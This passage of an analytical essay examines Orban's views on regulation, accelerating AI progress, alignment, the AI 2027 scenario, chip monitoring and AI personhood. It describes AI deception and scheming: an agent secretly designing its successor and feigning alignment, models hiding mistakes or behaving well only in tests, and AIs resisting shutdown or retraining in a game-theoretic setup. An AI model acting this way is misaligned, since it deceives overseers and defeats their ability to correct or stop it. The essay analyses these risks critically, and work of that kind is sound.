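In the same talk, Orban objects that Americans who aren't wealthy are "legally barred from investing in many high-growth opportunities". Private companies can raise money with few disclosures if they sell to "accredited investors". Individuals traditionally qualify with an income above $200,000 a year or a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home. Orban calls the restriction an inversion of fairness because it assumes that people without wealth can't make informed decisions.

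Defenders of the rule care about investors' losses as well as their judgment. A private startup doesn't have to publish audited accounts, its shares may be impossible to sell for ten years, and most startups fail. An investor with $2 million can lose $50,000 and carry on as before, but one with $60,000 in savings may have to put off retirement after the same loss. The most promising startups can also usually raise all the money they need from professional funds, so small investors might mainly see offers the funds had turned down.

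Orban still has a point, since the wealth test lets a careless heir invest and can exclude a careful analyst on a modest salary. Limiting how much of their savings people may risk would protect them without excluding them, and American crowdfunding rules already do something similar for small offerings. The tokenized shares he favours would be easier to divide and sell, but would give buyers no more information about the company.

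### Moving to Dubai

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the jurisdiction whose rules suit it best. Orban says crypto innovators moved from Switzerland to Malta, Singapore and Dubai, which forced the jurisdictions to compete. Whether that competition is healthy depends on who is harmed when something goes wrong.

Suppose an adult in Dubai buys a speculative token, knowing that it may become worthless, and loses $500. If Dubai allows this and another country forbids it, nobody else suffers, and both governments can learn from the comparison. Orban's argument works well in cases like this, where the buyer understood the risk. Customers of FTX, a crypto exchange that moved from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, had accepted that their coins might fall in price, but not that FTX would pass their money to its founder's trading firm. Billions of dollars were missing when the exchange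 collapsed in 2022.

Suppose a company moves to avoid safety tests on an AI model that can break into computer systems, and criminals use the model against hospitals in forty other countries. The host country gets the jobs and tax revenue while patients abroad are harmed, so when governments compete for companies, the one that checks least benefits. The hospitals can't protect themselves by choosing another jurisdiction. Orban seems to accept this argument for autonomous weapons, since he signed a call for a global ban, which would leave their makers no country to move to.

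Competition doesn't always lower standards, because a financial center has a reputation to protect. In 2025 Singapore told crypto firms that served only foreign customers to get a licence or stop. But concern for its reputation gives a government much more reason to prevent scandals at home than to prevent harm that nobody will trace back to it.

### The jolting paper

Orban also thinks that rules lag because technology is speeding up. In the panel talk, he says society had twenty years to adapt to the early internet but won't have that long with AI. He tries to express this idea mathematically in his July 2025 paper, *Jolting Technologies*.

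Let C(t) be the capability of AI at time t. The first derivative, C′, is the speed at which capability rises. The second, C″, is the acceleration, or how fast that speed rises. The third, C‴, which Orban calls the jolt, is how fast the acceleration rises. He defines superexponential growth as growth in which C‴ is positive.

But ordinary exponential growth also meets this definition. Suppose AI systems can solve 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 problems in successive years. The yearly gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Those gains rise by 1, 2 and 4, and those increases rise by 1 and 2, so the third differences are positive even though the doubling time never changes. Likewise, if C = e^(kt) with k above zero, the third derivative, C‴ = k³e^(kt), is always positive.

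Growth can have a positive jolt even when it is slower than exponential. If capability grows as the cube of time, the jolt, C‴, is a positive constant, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. From month 10, the first doubling takes 2.6 months and the second 3.3.

The cases differ in their relative growth rate, α = C′/C, which is the growth in capability as a proportion of its current level. The doubling time is roughly 0.69/α. In exponential growth α is constant. The doubling time shrinks only if α rises, which happens when C″ × C is greater than (C′)². That condition doesn't involve the third derivative. On a logarithmic chart, exponential growth is a straight line, and shrinking doubling times bend the line upward.

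Orban partly recognizes this. He writes that a positive third derivative is not enough to make doubling times shrink, but in the next paragraph he treats shrinking doubling times as its direct consequence.

He then tests a program for detecting jolts on simulated data. It catches 95% of real jolts at low noise, 92% at medium noise and 85% at high noise, but it also flags 5%, 8% and 15% of the series that contain no jolt. When jolts are rare, these false alarms can outnumber the real detections. If 10 of 100 series contain a jolt, then at high noise the detector will find eight or nine of them and also flag 13 or 14 series that don't. Orban simulated the data because he lacked long, consistent records of real AI performance, and he says validation on real-world data remains essential.

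### Are doubling times shrinking?

The best-known evidence comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Orban told an audience in Dubai that, two weeks after his paper came out, METR had found a new doubling time of four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, now put it at about 3.6 months.

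On this measure α has risen, so Orban was right about the direction, but it is less clear that it keeps rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability by checking how well each curve predicted later data. Three measures showed acceleration and the fourth did not. The best fit for the three was a single break around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Progress was two to three times faster after the break. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted well, so the data can't yet rule out a continuing acceleration. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

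One reason to expect more than one jump is that AI now helps to build AI. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a METR investigation found capabilities at the AI company Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

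Time horizons may also overstate what AI does in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's benchmark with records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises a more basic difficulty, that AI capability has no natural unit. He calculates that if time horizon were a true scale of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined. The choice of unit matters a great deal for Orban's definition. If a researcher measures an exponentially growing capability by its logarithm, the line becomes straight and the jolt disappears, although the models are the same.

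### Fewer rules or earlier ones?

Orban criticizes precaution, but he still wants governments to regulate AI. In the jolting paper, he asks for regulation that is "more agile, anticipatory, and adaptive". He wants governments to monitor AI progress continuously, form rapid response teams for new risks and invest in foresight. He recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, and sunset clauses, which force lawmakers to reconsider old rules. He also calls international cooperation critical.

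The call for foresight is hard to reconcile with his view that regulators have none, although he could answer that they should measure what AI can do now and guess less. The AI Act already includes one of his proposals, AI sandboxes, and each member state should have at least one in operation by August 2, 2027.

The speed of AI progress does make slow legislation a problem. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for uses such as sorting job applications from August 2026 to December 2027. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 22-fold in those sixteen months. A detailed rule about today's systems may be out of date before it applies, which is a good reason to write fewer such rules.

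But speed also makes it more dangerous to wait for harm before acting. The American method Orban described works only if a society survives its mistakes and has time to learn from each one. He told the Dubai audience that people would "make mistakes by the million and learn from them". Trial and error works well for improving a robot that waters plants, but it is too dangerous a way to learn whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

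So fast progress favours light, temporary rules where people can undo a mistake, and early safeguards where they can't. Lawmakers don't have to predict when a danger will arrive to write such safeguards. For example, a law could require stronger security as soon as a model passes a test of its ability to attack computer systems. Sunset clauses suit the temporary rules better than these safeguards, because a deadlocked parliament could let a safeguard lapse when people need it.

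### What Orban asks of governments

Orban also wants governments to take on new tasks. In the panel talk, he says that AI and robots will greatly reduce the role of human labour, and that society must value people independently of what they produce. He calls universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, the most straightforward way to do this. If governments do not adapt, he warns, "dignity and stability will erode". He also wants countries to build their own payment systems, and in the jolting paper he asks for retraining and social safety nets.

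Orban doesn't say how large the payment should be or who would fund it. He mentions experiments that give cryptocurrency to people who verify that they exist, but recipients can only pay rent with such a coin if someone else wants to buy it. Paying $1,000 a month to about 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government collects. In the 2024 interview he imagined economies that double every year or even every six months, and at that rate a modest tax would soon be enough. But the owners of the new wealth could try to move to Dubai, as the crypto founders did, and the state would need a way to tax them even if they wanted to leave.

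## Alignment, power and AI personhood in Orban's writing

Orban did not always expect AI to require so much of governments. In 2015 he finished *Something New: AIs and Us*, a book about what AI would do to civilization as a whole. He looks back on it in *Ten Years Later*, an undated essay that his website lists between talks from September 2025 and May 2026. He recalls arguing that AI, past certain thresholds, would change how societies coordinate, produce knowledge and act. The book's subject, he recalls, was not when machines would arrive or which tasks they would do better than people.

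The book also assumed that sufficiently advanced intelligences would recognize the value of cooperation, pluralism and shared goals. Orban now says this assumption needed far more rigorous treatment. It confuses how well a system pursues its goals with what those goals are. A good fraudster, for example, understands trust better than most honest people do and uses that understanding to steal from them. Cooperation is also most useful with a partner who has something to offer or can retaliate, so an AI might cooperate while it is weak and stop once it is strong.

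Orban lists three omissions in the book, the first being this neglect of alignment as a practical problem. Another is political economy, since the book set aside the concentration of capital, the behaviour of platforms and the rivalry between countries. It also lacked empirical grounding, because in 2015 nobody could yet measure much of what researchers now track, such as how a model's performance improves with its size. He regards these gaps as marks of an earlier phase of the debate rather than as failures. That is fair for the missing data but rather generous for alignment, because Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argued at length that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, had come out in 2014.

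### Alignment as institutional design

Orban says that if he wrote the book today, he would treat alignment "as institutional design rather than a property of models alone". His reasons are that organizations are spreading AI long before anyone fully understands it, and that power follows from how they deploy it and what they gain by doing so, whatever anyone intended. He does not propose an institution, a rule or a test, so readers have to infer what his approach would mean in practice.

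Suppose a company's new model sometimes hides its mistakes from users. The safety team wants two months to fix this, but a competitor will launch in three weeks and the managers' bonuses depend on being first. A researcher who examines only the model will find a technical fault. But the fault reaches the public because of the bonuses and the competitor, so an institutional designer would start with those pressures.

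The company could tie part of the bonus to problems that users discover in the following year. It could also require a second signature for a launch, from someone the chief executive can't dismiss. Lawmakers could require an outside audit, although an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. They could also make the company liable for the harm its model does, which works well for ordinary accidents but badly for catastrophes. If a launch has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage, the expected harm is $5 billion. But a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $500 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if any insurer would sell it.

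None of these measures makes the model honest, and an auditor can certify little without being able to tell an honest model from one that behaves well only in tests. This is why the word "alone" matters in Orban's formula. Engineers have to find out what a model will do, and institutions decide whether anyone acts on the findings.

Orban surveyed AI users and found that the longer people use AI, the more they expect it to benefit them personally, although they also fear it may harm society. In his Dubai talk of September 2025, he called this a paradox and answered that whatever is good for every person must also be good for society, provided people want it to be. If that were true, institutional design would be unnecessary. But a job applicant gains by having AI write 200 applications, and when everyone does so, employers stop reading them. Each applicant can want a better system and still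 have to keep sending applications. *Ten Years Later*, which describes a decade of "misaligned incentives in human institutions", is a better guide to his view and probably the later work.

### The AI 2027 commentary

Orban was already worried about the technical side of alignment in April 2025, when he wrote about *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the near future. *AI 2027* follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, as it uses AI to speed up AI research and races a Chinese rival. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings and presented the scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

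In a commentary with the same title, Orban called alignment "scientifically unresolved", in the real world as well as in the story. He rejected the old objection that AIs have no goals of their own and only people can give them harmful ones. He wrote that an agent with a task does what the task requires, and that training rewards it for succeeding. He was less convincing about why alignment is hard. He said developers want models to be obedient, truthful and honest but also to refuse illegal requests, and that achieving both is impossible. But a model can refuse to help with a bioweapon and be honest about refusing. Only obedience conflicts with refusal, and a developer can rank one above the other. It is harder to know whether the model has adopted the ranking. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that a company can train a model on its written rules but "can't check to see whether or not it worked".

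In Orban's retelling, OpenBrain's Agent 4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent 4's goals, and the company discovers this through monitoring. An American committee then votes on whether to continue. In one ending, the committee chooses to continue, and the successor pretends to be aligned, releases a bioweapon and kills everyone. In the other, the committee decides against continuing, and OpenBrain shuts Agent 4 down and builds trustworthy hardware with an older AI's help. The United States and China agree to monitor the whole world so that powerful AI runs only on such hardware.

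Orban noticed that the future in the scenario divides where "just a handful of people" choose caution, and he didn't object. He urged readers to talk about the scenario, contact their representatives, design policy and, if they had the skills, work on AI safety. A year earlier, in *Guest on The Futurists Live*, he had said that people too often trust centralized decision-making and that governments "often make tragically stupid decisions". He could consistently hold that view and still encourage lobbying, but he had also said that governments adapt better the faster they get feedback, and the committee in the scenario votes once and gets no feedback until it is too late.

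### Could a decentralized order monitor the world's chips?

Spreading decision power among many parties can make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether each party can go ahead alone or only block the others. Suppose ten developers decide independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of recklessly training a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does so is 65 percent. If a training run instead needs approval from three independent bodies, and each wrongly approves 10 percent of dangerous runs, all three will approve only one dangerous run in a thousand. But three bodies will also block more useful projects than one would.

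When Orban praises decentralization, he usually means many people trying things and learning quickly. Decentralization can also mean that several parties must agree before something happens, and blockchain engineers already have a tool for this. A multi-signature wallet releases money only when several people sign with separate keys. Chip makers could in principle build AI processors that run very large jobs only with signatures from Washington, Beijing and a third party. Orban doesn't propose this, and his summary of *AI 2027* suggests a weakness in it. In that scenario, OpenBrain's AIs advise the American government, so signatories that look independent might all take advice from the system they are supposed to judge.

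The monitors in the good ending would have to know where the chips are, find out what they compute and stop anyone who cheats. A blockchain could keep a register of chips that no government could secretly alter, but it couldn't confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is, just as Ana's smart contract couldn't verify whether an item was a camera or a brick. Cryptographic proofs might one day show which program a chip ran without exposing a company's secrets. But if an owner refuses to let inspectors in, somebody has to be able to impose sanctions or send in the police, and a network of volunteers can't. Even states would find it hard. In the scenario, China holds about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, partly because of smuggled Taiwanese chips.

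Monitoring looks possible only because very few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave. If manufacturing spread as widely as Orban's manifesto predicts, there would no longer be a small number of factories to inspect. On this point, the safer future he hopes for depends on a concentration of manufacturing that he expects technology to end.

He could reconcile the two by asking for a few central rules and leaving everything else decentralized. An international body would track the largest collections of chips and limit the largest training runs. People, companies and towns would decide which smaller models to run, how their agents pay and how hospitals may use AI. Orban has not proposed this division, but some of his remarks fit it. In the 2024 conversation he described heat so extreme that a power cut could kill millions within hours.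 Nobody can handle that while it is happening, he said, so it "must be handled before the fact". The same would apply to an AI that people can no longer switch off.

The central monitoring body would be difficult to keep small, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 3,000 in five years, and inspectors will have to visit universities and mid-sized companies. Open-weight models make this worse, because running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. Orban has warned against this kind of ever-expanding body, and his followers would have good reason to ask who could reduce its reach later.

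### Dumb machines and smart ones

Five months after his commentary, Orban told the Dubai audience, "Our most dangerous enemies are not smart machines, but dumb machines." He imagined a suicidal pilot ordering a plane to fly into a mountain. A smart plane, he said, would answer that it doesn't want to die or to kill everyone else on board. A Germanwings co-pilot killed 150 people this way in 2015.

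Orban is right about most of the deaths that machines cause today. But his plane overrides the person in command and wants to go on existing, and these traits make the agents in *AI 2027* dangerous. The plane doesn't need to want to exist, since some fighter jets already pull up automatically before they hit the ground without any such desire. Alignment protects the passengers, because an aligned plane reliably follows a good rule.

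Orban compares dumb machines with smart machines that have good goals. To compare them with smart machines in general, he would need to estimate how likely the goals are to be bad. A 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, or eighty years of road deaths at his figure of a million a year. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million can agree with the Dubai line, but it is hard to see how someone who finds *AI 2027* plausible can. Orban might answer that the speeches serve different purposes. In the same talk he says that frightening stories can become "self-preventing prophecies", and that optimism helps people build what they hope for.

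When Orban says in the talk that the complexity of the coming world "requires AI to be managed", he seems to mean that people will need AI to help them manage the world, since his next sentence is "We won't be able to do it alone." The phrase is easy to misread as a call for oversight of AI.

### Rights as a way to keep the peace

In May 2026 Orban gave a talk at Milan's Bicocca university called *Artificial Persons, Human Freedoms*. His site's list of posts describes it in a single line, where he presents "the rights of AIs as a path to flourishing in the 21st century". He does not specify there which rights he means or which AIs would have them. He had discussed the subject briefly in the earlier *AI 2027* commentary, where he asked whether people should fear turning AIs off. He wrote there that humanity's survival was paramount, but also that he wanted values such as curiosity and awe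 to survive "with us, or in any form".

Legal personhood is the status of holding rights and duties in law, as humans and companies do. Some people want it for AIs because AIs might suffer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue for a limited version for the sake of humans, and their argument works even if no AI is conscious. Their theory of governance describes one specific way that rights for AIs could help people flourish.

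They begin with an AI that can plan strategically and whose goals only partly match its owner's. Under current law, the owner may shut it down or retrain it at will, and has good reason to, because a system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40 percent is worth much less than a replacement that overlaps by 80 percent. The AI can't achieve its goals once it is replaced, so it has a reason to resist. Each side can leave the other alone or try to disable it. The made-up numbers below show how each side fares, with higher numbers being better.

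| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 3, AI 3 | Humans 0, AI 5 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5, AI 0 | Humans 1, AI 1 |

Whatever the AI does, humans do better by attacking. They get 5 instead of 3 if the AI is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if it attacks. The AI reasons the same way, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both attack and get 1, when both could have had 3.

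Punishment would do little to deter an AI that already expects to lose everything. Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be shut down would also fail, because humans can't credibly promise to honour it as AIs grow more capable, and because it helps the AI only by making humans worse off. A grand peace treaty would be no better, since after a breach there might be nobody left to sue.

Salib and Goldstein propose small bargains. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue for damage, an AI might supply a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power to spend on its own goals. Each bargain leaves both sides better off, and over many years the gains become enormous. If trade adds 4 to each side's payoff when both are peaceful, humans facing a peaceful AI get 7 from peace and only 5 from attacking. But if humans expect an attack, striking is still better, so trade makes peace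 possible without guaranteeing it. Each side must expect the other to keep the peace, and Salib and Goldstein think the law could help create that shared expectation.

Salib and Goldstein's argument has much in common with Orban's thinking. Orban holds that "voluntary participation creates positive-sum outcomes", and his 2015 book assumed that AIs would see this. Salib and Goldstein work out when they would. They limit the argument to moderately powerful AIs, since people can switch off a weak one and a very strong one may need nothing from people. They add that AIs could come into conflict even if each were perfectly aligned with its owners, because the owners have conflicts with each other. Orban expects every country to have its own sovereign AI, but that would not bring peace by itself.

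How long the peace lasts depends on whether humans still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they will, because of comparative advantage. If an hour of an AI's time is worth $1,000, it gains by paying a person $20 for an hour of simpler work, even if it could do that work faster itself. But an AI can copy itself, and if another copy costs $5 an hour to run and does the same work, nobody will pay the person $20. The argument holds only while computing power is scarce enough to keep copies expensive.

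### Who answers for an artificial person?

In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) calls AI personhood "a profoundly bad idea". He works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, and wrote soon after Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations". His most practical objection is that personhood would let a company escape liability. The company could set up an AI as a separate person, have it take risks the company would not take in its own name, and let it go bankrupt when someone gets hurt.

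Companies already do this with subsidiaries, and lawmakers have ways to limit it. They could require an artificial person to hold enough money or insurance to cover the harm it might do, and keep its maker liable for defects. Salib and Goldstein's proposal does not require releasing the maker from liability. But lawmakers would have to include these protections when they grant the new status, and a government competing to attract AI companies would be tempted to leave them out.

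Brakel also doubts that an AI can bear responsibility. Nobody knows whether taking its money works like a fine, or whether threatening to switch it off deters it as prison deters a person. Salib and Goldstein have a partial answer, since an AI that needs its property to pursue its goals has something to lose. But this addresses only deterrence and not blame, because the family of someone an AI has killed may want a person to answer for the death, and taking the AI's money won't satisfy them.

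Pope Leo XIV takes a similar view in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to Brakel, the Pope wrote that AI systems do not "bear responsibility for consequences" and insisted that the people who design and deploy them stay accountable. A law could meet that demand and still let an AI own property, provided those people remained liable for what the AI did.

The ease of copying AIs is a stronger objection to some rights than to others. Brakel separates "thin" personhood, which lets companies own property, make contracts and sue, from "thick" personhood, which includes free speech and the vote. A million copies with votes could take over an election overnight, but copies with property rights would not become richer just by being numerous. They could still earn money quickly and spend it on lobbying, as the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears, so a law granting property rights would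 also need to restrict political spending. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, add that frontier systems behave more like swarms than individuals, so it is unclear who the person would be. They also argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, but that does not affect Salib and Goldstein's case.

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that American law could allow an off-switch even if some AIs counted as full natural persons. They are responding to the main worry of many opponents of AI rights, that an AI with rights could sue to prevent its shutdown. Courts already balance one party's rights against another's safety, and suspending an AI is reversible if its weights and current state are stored. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Suspension would also give the AI less reason to resist, provided it believed that someone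 would eventually turn it back on.

Personhood raises a further difficulty for Orban because a network can't confer it. A smart contract can already let an AI hold and spend cryptocurrency without anyone's permission, but an AI can sue a thief or own a building only if a court recognizes it as a person. The court must also be able to enforce its judgments against the AI, even if the AI has copied itself onto servers in another country.
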